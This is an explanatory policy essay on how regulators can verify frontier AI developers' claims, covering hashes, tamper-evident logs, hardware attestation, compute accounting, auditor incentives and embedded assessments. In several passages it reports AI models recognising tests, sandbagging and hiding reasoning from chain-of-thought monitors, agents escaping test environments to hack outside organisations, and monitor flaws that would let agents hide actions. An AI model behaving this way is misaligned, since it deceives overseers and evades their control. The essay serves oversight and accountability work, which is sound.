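Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching chains of thought for remarks such as "this looks like a test". This gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also describes a study that trained models on invented documents about how safety tests work. The models then scored as safer without mentioning that they were being tested. Chains of thought may also be getting less informative. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor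 to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, and that it could do badly on a test without getting caught when told to. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from experiments where it told the model to evade monitoring.

Apollo Research couldn't produce meaningful results on Claude Opus 4.6 because the model too often recognised that it was being tested, according to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum post about Anthropic's safety report on the model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at UK AISI tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. But UK AISI cautions that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

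Experts disagree about how much this undermines testing. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models aren't pursuing goals beyond the task when they game it. Both could be right, since Selsam was describing a trend and Mallen was describing current models.

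Building tests from real work can reduce the distortion caused by a model's awareness of being tested. A regulator can also repeat Anthropic's experiment and compare the model's behaviour with and without that awareness suppressed. This requires white-box access, because the regulator has to change the model's activations. A regulator with only black-box access has few ways to find out whether a model that passed a test behaved well only because it recognised the test.

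### How the EU got hold of frontier models

In May 2026, the European Commission had no hands-on access to Anthropic's Mythos. When a journalist asked whether it had requested access, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question, The Decoder reported. The Commission hadn't decided which EU body should receive the model OpenAI had offered. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Regnier also said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

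Anthropic gave way before then, at least in principle. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join a programme in which selected organisations test Mythos. The EU may have caused part of the delay that followed. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said that the EU still had to set up a secure way to use the model. This precaution was reasonable, because anyone who broke into ENISA could have gained a powerful hacking tool.

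On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic had released that version to selected partners three months earlier. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* puts the delay at five months, counting from Anthropic's first announcement of Mythos in April. ENISA received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

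The EU therefore has access it lacked in May, but apparently still by agreement. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and nothing in these reports suggests that the Commission used its legal power to evaluate models. The negotiations may have gone better because August was approaching, although the Commission hasn't said so. ENISA's job differs from the AI Office's. ENISA can find out how well Mythos hacks, which helps it warn hospitals and power companies, but this reveals little about whether Anthropic follows its safety framework.

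In November, the AI Office chose a group led by the consulting firm Capgemini to develop tests of hacking ability and carry out assessments on demand, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The group includes France's national testing laboratory.

ENISA may not be testing the version that matters most. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency doesn't have the newer Mythos 5.1, and The Next Web notes that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA is testing.

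### Fixing a model's identity with a hash

A cryptographic hash can at least prevent confusion about which model someone tested. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. To cheat, a developer would have to construct two different models with the same SHA-256 hash, which would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make.

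A regulator could use it like this:

1. At the start of a test, the developer calculates the hash of the model's weights in the presence of the testers, who write it down.
2. The testers run their tests on that copy.
3. At launch, the developer signs an attestation that gives the hash of the model it is putting into service.
4. The regulator compares the two hashes. If they match, the weights are identical.

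The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the developer can hand it over without risk. But any change to the weights, however harmless, produces a new hash. For example, developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed copy has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically. The regulator then knows that the model changed and can ask about it.

The weights are also only part of the product. OpenAI's fix for GPT-5.5 could have changed only its filters. The developer therefore has to hash everything that affects behaviour, including standing instructions, filters, tools and settings, and list these hashes in one file. The hash of that file then identifies the whole configuration.

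### Making a log tamper-evident

A regulator could protect a log in the same way, by collecting one hash of the whole log every hour. But it would need the whole log to check a single entry. A hash tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle invented in 1979, avoids this.

For example, a developer with a log of eight entries hashes each entry. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four. Repeating this gives two hashes, then one. This last hash, the root, depends on every entry, so changing any entry changes the root. The developer sends the root to the regulator and keeps the log.

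Months later, the regulator asks for entry 5. The developer supplies the entry and three hashes: one for entry 6, one for the pair 7 and 8, and one for the group 1 to 4. The regulator hashes entry 5 and combines the result with the three hashes, in that order, to compute a root. If this matches the root it received months ago, the developer hasn't altered the entry since.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 640 bytes.

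Hash trees make random sampling much harder for a developer to cheat. If the developer sends the number of entries along with each root, the regulator can pick an entry at random, say number 614,203, and the developer has to produce it as it stood when the root was sent, without replacing or editing it. If OpenAI had been sending hourly roots in June, nobody could have rewritten the record of the 27 June alert undetected after the attack became public. A developer could still falsify an entry within the first hour, before the root is sent, or write something untrue from the start.

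Public logs built on hash trees are a mature technology. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity, unless they appear in such logs, which hold billions of entries. Deciding what to log is the difficult part for a developer.

### Hardware that attests which program ran

A hash that the developer calculates proves little about what is running on its servers at the moment. The developer could read out the hash of the approved model while customers use another. Secure hardware is meant to solve this. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip, and the check then works as follows:

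1. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, including the program that loads the model.
2. That program hashes the model's weights as it loads them.
3. The regulator sends a fresh random number, so that the developer can't reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the hashes together with the random number.
5. The regulator checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

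If everything matches, the regulator knows which program ran on that chip. The regulator could use the same check to confirm that a monitor was running next to the model, but only if someone had first read the monitor's source code and recorded its hash. Someone has to read the code because attestation does not show whether the monitor works well.

Some of this is already in commercial use. Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported such attestations since the H100 generation, and Apple publishes the hashes of the software on the servers that run some of its AI features. But the designers of secure hardware were mostly guarding against outsiders, such as a hacker on the network, while a regulator has to worry about the company that owns the machine and can open it. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment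 costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD processors. They could then use the keys to forge attestations, including some for Nvidia's chips. Seals, cameras and surprise visits would make such an attack harder, but they would again require the regulator to have people on the premises.

### Proving a calculation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could give the regulator a hash of its weights and later prove that a particular answer came from the model with that hash, while keeping the weights secret. To do this, the developer translates the model's calculation into a very large set of equations and uses them to produce a short proof, which the regulator can check quickly without trusting the hardware or its owner.

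Producing the proof is slow. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. An ordinary chip performs the same pass in under a second, so the proof took roughly a thousand times longer. If the same ratio held for training, proving a 90-day run would take almost 250 years on the same machines.

Methods have improved, but Charnock and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves (protected areas inside a processor) probably have to become more efficient on large calculations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. No frontier developer appears to have used either to prove anything to a regulator about an entire training run.

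Repeating a sample of the work takes much less computation. The start-up Prime Intellect did this in 2025 when it trained a model with 32 billion weights on strangers' computers. Each computer had to submit a compact fingerprint of its activations along with its output. A checker could then confirm that the computer had used the right model, in much less time than the original work took. The fingerprint tolerates small rounding differences between chips, which would change an ordinary hash. The method worked on this moderately sized model. However, the checker needs a copy of the weights, which are the company's most valuable secret, so a regulator would have to work on the developer's servers or hold its own copy.

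### Accounting for computing power

In compute accounting, the regulator estimates how many calculations the developer's chips could have performed and compares this with the work the developer declares.

Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations a second, and that they achieve 40% of this because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the chips would perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 calculations. The developer says it used the chips to train a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight for each token, so this run would need 6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion = 6 × 10^25. The two figures are close, so there is no sign of a second large training run.

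The 40% is an estimate, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. If the chips achieved 45%, the total would be 7 × 10^25, which leaves room for another 10^25 calculations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Running a finished model also takes far less compute than training one. Several hundred agents would probably occupy 1% of these chips or less, so compute accounting would not have revealed the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

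### Looking for what nobody recorded

None of these methods can prove that the developer recorded everything, although they can prove that nobody changed a record. A hash tree will pass verification even if the developer never logged the research environment. An attestation covers only the chips that the regulator asks about, not a server in another building.

Virkkunen said in Lisbon in November 2026 that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked the full picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She explained that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. It received the answers on 24 November, according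 to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

To test for omissions, the regulator needs measurements that someone takes for another purpose and that the developer can't easily edit:

| Source | What to compare | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills from a cloud company | Chip-hours on the bill with chip-hours in the developer's log | Whole projects that the log leaves out | What the chips were doing; chips that the developer owns |
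| Electricity meters | Power used with the power that the declared work should need | Large undeclared workloads, including on the developer's own chips | Small workloads |
| Network records | Connections out of an environment with those it should be able to make | Agents that get out of a supposedly isolated environment | The content of encrypted traffic; anything that stays inside |

Cloud bills are the easiest to use because both sides already count in chip-hours. The regulator can look for a shortfall just as it would with the developer's own billing log, but the developer can't edit the cloud company's figures. Cloud companies may not volunteer this data.

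Electricity use is harder to hide but also harder to interpret. The 20,000 chips in the example might draw about 28 megawatts with their servers and cooling. An undeclared project on 2,000 of them could add up to 2.8 megawatts, which a meter would show if those chips should have been idle. A few hundred agents on 200 chips would add 0.28 megawatts at most, and a warm afternoon can change the cooling load by more than that. The pattern of use over time can also help, because training tends to draw steady power for weeks, while the power used for serving customers rises and falls with their working day.

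Network records are the best suited to detecting incidents like those of summer 2026. An isolated environment should make almost no outside connections, so even a little traffic is suspicious. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during hacking tests because its testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet, KultureGeek reports. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A simple count of outgoing connections could have exposed the problem on the first day.

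At OpenAI the traffic would have been harder to spot. Its agents got out through a flaw in a server that fetched software packages for the test environment, so some outside connections from that server were normal. AI companies also regularly download from Hugging Face. Someone would have had to notice that the amount, timing or direction of the traffic was odd.

A regulator can also try to prevent omissions by requiring that only logged jobs can run. Chrome keeps the certificate logs nearly complete in a similar way, by showing visitors a warning page if a website's new certificate isn't logged. A developer's chips could be set up to run only jobs that carry a signed receipt from the log, and secure hardware could attest that the chips enforce this rule. Someone could still log a hacking evaluation as "coding work", and the rule would apply only to chips that the regulator knows about. To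 find the others, the regulator would again need to check invoices and electricity meters.

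## Relying on auditors the developer pays

Comparing bills, logs and test results at about ten developers takes more specialists than most regulators employ. A regulator can leave much of this work to private auditors, as financial regulators do with company accounts. But the regulator then has to rely on auditors who usually depend on the company they examine for their fee and next contract.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

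Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which goes further than the laws of California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In most other respects it closely follows those two laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

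California passed two laws on 9 September. SB 813 deals with organisations that verify the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. The table is based on the texts of Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) and California's SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

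| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
| Who selects the auditor? | The developer | Whoever wants an audit |
| Who pays? | The developer; the fee must not depend on the result | The developer may pay, at market rates; the fee must not depend on the result |
| Who decides what the auditor examines? | The law: compliance with its rules on safety frameworks, published reports and truthful statements | The parties to the contract |
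| Who checks the auditor? | No particular authority | A state agency, which will set rules for approving auditors and withdrawing approval |
| Who receives the findings? | The developer, in full; the state and the public, with redactions | The law doesn't say; the state gets a yearly report on the auditor's methods and funding |

In Illinois, the auditor may see everything "reasonably necessary", including the full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read these on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets, but they could leave the auditor with few working papers for anyone else to check.

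The audit report has to state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor has to sign it. Brundage and colleagues mention evidence from financial auditing that such signatures improve the results.

The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If those authorities ask for the report, they are still entitled only to a redacted version. As in California, the developer can black out trade secrets and security details if it explains why. A finding that agents can escape a test environment might well count as a security detail. Another clause exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain one sometimes,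 perhaps by subpoena.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation, but the law has no penalty for a careless auditor. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", though Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for frontier AI.

California has until 1 January 2028 to write its rules for approving auditors. It can then withdraw approval for conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports or poor cybersecurity, among other reasons. Developers have some reason to use an approved auditor, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm can treat an audit that met the identified standards as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence.

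The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on 29 September 2026 in which the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a developer could comply by letting an auditor of its choice examine one model for three weeks.

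### Four levels of assurance

Audits can differ greatly in what they establish. Brundage and colleagues want "frontier AI auditing" to mean that outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information rigorously verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The evaluation matters because a developer can describe its practices truthfully even when they are bad.

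They also want auditors to examine the company as a whole. An auditor who assesses a flagship product correctly can still miss a riskier internal model, as anyone who audited only OpenAI's public models before July would have. Their proposal has four levels. The costs are their rough estimates, and the last column gives their view in January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss | Feasible? |
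|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; chains of thought; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company conceals | Yes |
| 2, moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in other areas; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | By mid-2026, with investment |
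| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; any process or decision; continuing access to internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

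At level 1 the auditor mostly believes what the developer says. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits of this kind. At level 2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. For example, it reruns a sample of the developer's tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one in use. It still assumes that the areas it sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

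Level 3 removes most of the need for sampling because the auditor can look at anything and reviews major decisions as they are made. This amounts to embedded access. Level 4 is for readers of the audit who expect the company to cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses for it such as verifying an agreement between the US and China.

A level 1 audit of OpenAI in June 2026 would almost certainly have missed what its agents were doing. A level 2 auditor might have caught it, because it interviews staff across departments and sees how they handled past alerts, but only if its sample had included the research environment. On 27 June, a level 3 auditor could have questioned that day's decision to let the hacking evaluation continue, if staff had treated it as a safety decision.

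Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and, in the near term, level 2 for the most advanced. Several of them work for organisations that assess models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they would benefit from more demand for audits, but they also know from experience how little can be done in three weeks.

The Illinois law doesn't specify a level. A short review of documents might satisfy it, and the public might take "independently audited" to mean far more. Financial auditors have the same problem, because some people believe a clean audit rules out fraud. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every report to state its level, its scope and any access the company refused.

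### What silence is worth to an auditor

Deeper access helps only if the auditor reports what it finds. The economist Jean Tirole modelled this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) with three parties, which here would be the regulator, the auditor (his "supervisor") and the developer.

The regulator can't observe the firm, so it relies on the supervisor, who may or may not find evidence against the firm. The supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent any. Collusion is possible because the regulator can't tell whether a report of "nothing found" is true.

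Suppose the firm would lose an amount *L* if the evidence came out. It would then pay up to *L* for silence. Secret favours are awkward to deliver, so only a fraction *k* of that value reaches the supervisor. The supervisor reports truthfully only if

reward for reporting ≥ *k* × *L*.

Suppose a developer would lose €150 million if its auditor revealed that it had skipped safety tests. The developer doesn't have to bribe the auditor, because the prospect of future work already gives the auditor a reason to stay silent. If the auditor makes a profit of €300,000 on each yearly audit and expects five more if the relationship stays friendly, silence is worth €1.5 million to it, or 1% of what the developer stands to lose. Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a clean report, but it also rules out extra pay for a critical one, and the developer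 can still hire someone else the next year.

The regulator could pay the auditor more than €1.5 million for each proven violation. It could also make hiding evidence riskier with a second check. If that check had a 20% chance of exposing the evidence, and an exposed auditor would lose its approval and €10 million in future business, the expected loss of €2 million would outweigh the benefit of keeping quiet.

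The regulator can also make silence less valuable by taking away the developer's power to renew the auditor's contract. Or it can reduce *L*. If a bad report led to three months for repairs instead of an immediate ban, the developer would have less reason to hide it. But the developer would also have less reason to avoid a bad report in the first place, and Tirole's approach implies that a regulator worried about collusion may have to accept weaker incentives for the firm.

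Developers can also influence auditors by controlling access to their models. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors need good relations with a developer to see its next model, which puts some pressure even on a non-profit that takes no fee. A legal right of access would relieve that pressure, but paying the non-profit from public funds would not.

### Paying auditors only when they catch someone

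*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how rewarding auditors for each violation they find can go wrong. The paper models a market in which governments license private regulators and AI companies must use one. These regulators have more powers than an ordinary auditor, but they face the same choice between investing in good detection tools and saving the money.

Suppose thorough work costs an auditor 1 unit more than careless work and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while careless work catches none. The government pays a bounty of 2 units for each unsafe company caught. As long as companies are unsafe, a thorough auditor earns 0.2 units on average (0.6 × 2 − 1) and a careless one earns nothing, so auditors have a financial reason to be thorough.

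In the model, though, companies can see how thorough the auditor is, and they behave safely if it is thorough enough. The thorough auditor then has no unsafe companies to catch, so it loses 1 unit each time and stops investing. The companies notice and become unsafe again. In the simulations, the market ends up with careless auditors and unsafe companies, much as it would without any auditors. This closely resembles the game between inspectors and offenders that Tsebelis described.

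Bova and colleagues propose "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays the auditor whether or not the auditor finds anything, but takes the money back if the auditor turns out to have missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, a thorough auditor whose companies act safely keeps 0.2 after its extra costs. A careless auditor has to return the payment, because its companies act unsafely and it fails to notice. Thorough work therefore pays better, even when there are no violations to find.

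The improvement is incomplete because some auditors in the simulations relax once companies have behaved safely for a long time, and unsafe behaviour then returns for a while. Very generous payments reduce this problem, but they also lead auditors to slow down development that carries little risk.

The bigger difficulty is that somebody has to discover the violations the auditor missed. Bova and colleagues assume in their model that the government does. If it discovered only a quarter of them, a careless auditor would keep its payment three times out of four. The payment would then have to be more than four times the extra cost of thorough work, instead of just more than that cost. Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs strong monitoring of its own, so a regulator can't fully replace its inspectors with their scheme.

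### The 2013 experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Its environmental regulator had long required each plant with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report by a private auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

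The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers picked 233 plants by lot for the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. They made four changes at the selected plants:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could no longer choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, fixed in advance.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges went back to a random 20% of the sites and measured the same pollutants again.
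- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the second team.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements put the share at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just under the limit.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked at plants with and without the new rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the rules applied. The improvement therefore came from the changed incentives rather than from more honest people entering the business.

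The selected plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The reduction came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because Gujarat's regulator tended to save severe penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme cases. Truthful reports thus led to cleaner air and water, but only with a regulator that received them and sometimes acted on them.

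The selected plants got random assignment of auditors, central payment and second measurements together, so the experiment can't show which change produced the effect. Pay for accuracy was added a year later, but comparing the two years doesn't isolate its effect, because by then the auditors had also learned that the second measurements really happened. The size of the fee may also have mattered, since the researchers set it high enough to cover a proper audit, which the market price under the old system often didn't.

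Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audit scheme in 2015. Tirole's model gives some support for a regulator adopting only random assignment, because in the model it lowers the value of an auditor's silence. But the experiment doesn't show that random assignment works on its own.

Auditing an AI developer also differs from auditing smoke emissions in Gujarat. Engineers can check a smoke reading by measuring again, but there is no equivalent check on an auditor's opinion that a company's managers take warnings seriously. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to make random assignment possible.

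### Designing audits with few auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent assessments of frontier AI safety. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but it doesn't sell audits.

There may be enough auditors to provide moderate assurance. If a level 2 audit takes ten people four months, auditing ten developers every year would occupy about 33 people full-time. Level 3 audits, with twenty people working permanently on each developer, would take 200 people, which is most of the profession, and audit organisations have other work to do.

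Changing who pays does not require more auditors. Ten level 2 audits would cost about $10 million a year at Brundage and colleagues' prices, and a levy on developers could cover this. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, so it has part of a collection system in place. A levy would also let the regulator set a fee that covers thorough work. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers could pay instead, because an insurer loses money if an auditor understates a risk, but they found little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

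Random assignment is harder when few auditors are qualified. Only one or two organisations may be able to test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and random assignment is pointless if there is only one. Larger accounting or security firms could supply the lead auditors, who would hire specialists for particular tests. The regulator would have to assign the specialists too. Otherwise the same three or four organisations would work on every audit and would want to stay on good terms with every developer.

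Strict independence rules shrink the pool of auditors further. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of their income. To keep each client at 10%, a firm that audited only frontier developers would have to audit all ten for equal fees, which would leave none for its competitors. Many experts also own shares in the companies where they used to work. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let others on the team hold them if they disclose it. Someone who recently left a developer could still do narrow technical work on its audit.

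Repeating a fifth of the tests within each audit is cheaper than a full second audit of every fifth developer, which would take a second team that may not exist. Suppose an auditor reports 100 test results, ten of them made up. A random sample of 20 would include at least one invented result about 90% of the time. The regulator's own staff could repeat the tests if the developer keeps an unchanged copy of the model and the auditor keeps proper notes. Illinois would have to stop developers from restricting note-taking so severely that nobody could retrace the work.

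The regulator can pay auditors a bonus for accuracy on measurements that a second team can repeat, such as a monitor's miss rate. The bonus should probably be small. If most of the fee depended on these measurements, auditors would have good reason to focus on them and neglect the staff interviews, where they are more likely to learn that one team has seen agents reaching the internet.

Heavy penalties for missed violations would be risky too. An organisation with 20 employees can't pay damages large enough to cover a frontier developer's mistakes, and Brundage and colleagues warn that fear of lawsuits could make auditors refuse the most dangerous systems. A small firm can survive having to return its fee, as in the vigilant scheme. Withdrawing the firm's approval is a stronger penalty, but the regulator may hesitate to use it if that leaves nobody to audit biological risks. Financial regulators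 have faced the same problem since the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 over its work for the energy company Enron, which left only four firms large enough to audit most of the world's biggest companies.

The Enron scandal also led the US to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects financial auditors and can bar them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. It would need fewer experts than the audits themselves, but it would have to recruit them from the same few hundred people and pay well, because developers are hiring from that group too. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics for part of the work, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills.

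A developer that writes the auditor's instructions can also steer the auditor away from trouble without lying, as happened when the brief for METR and Redwood left out May and June. A regulator could set a minimum scope that includes internal models and past alerts, and let the auditor extend it. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst, which is an established practice in financial auditing.

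Sending the full report to the regulator on the day the developer receives it would take none of the auditors' time. Staff might speak less freely if they knew the regulator would read everything, and the regulator would have to securely store descriptions of unfixed weaknesses. But in Gujarat, plants cleaned up when truthful reports reached an authority that could close them, and in Illinois, the developer first decides which parts of the report to black out.

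## Independent assessors working inside the companies

An auditor who reads files for a few weeks each year can miss something that a team of engineers knows. Embedded assessors are more likely to hear about it, because they work in the developer's offices with access to its systems and staff, and they could pass what they learn to a regulator. But the assessors who have been inside frontier developers so far worked under agreements with those companies, whereas resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants work for the regulator.

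### Three engagements in 2026

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, date the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems to March 2026. (Most of them work at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.) One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One could make the system misclassify agents' actions, which greatly reduced the chance that a monitor would look at them. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

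A request for information would not have revealed the flaw, because Anthropic didn't know about it and so had no record of it. METR published a report with sensitive details removed, so regulators could read about the problem at the same time as the public. The report provided no assurance about the parts of the monitoring that METR hadn't tested.

METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI twice in July and August, on what appear to be separate assignments. One was to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers first had two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days.

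According to Charnock and colleagues, the researchers couldn't query the model involved or directly access data about the infrastructure. There was also far too much material for three people, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Working on site still helped, because the team could ask how OpenAI had put together the data it supplied. The team also requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first set proved limited.

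The other assignment was a review of OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood sent one researcher each, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

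OpenAI received a 61-page report on the review. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. METR and Redwood could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had removed from it. A regulator with only the summary would have learned that the monitoring had serious gaps in July, but would have learned little about where they were or whether they still existed.

The summary is also useful because regulators now know that the 61-page report exists, and the AI Office could ask OpenAI for it by name. But if regulators did this often, developers might ask assessors to put less in writing.

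### What OpenAI promised and what it agreed to

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that OpenAI would extend outside assessments to models still in training, but had named no partner and set no terms of access.

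It is unclear how far Anthropic has carried out its promise of an ongoing arrangement. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz mentions a second essay by Amodei, about AI legislation and steps Anthropic has taken on its own, but he doesn't say whether embedding evaluators is one of those steps.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors were to get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include model versions saved during training, source code, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible.

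Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. This is by far the largest effort of its kind whose size is public. If all six work full-time, it involves about eight times the working time of the three earlier engagements combined.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within the limits of this run and the agreed access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

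A regulator can probably expect the least from Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

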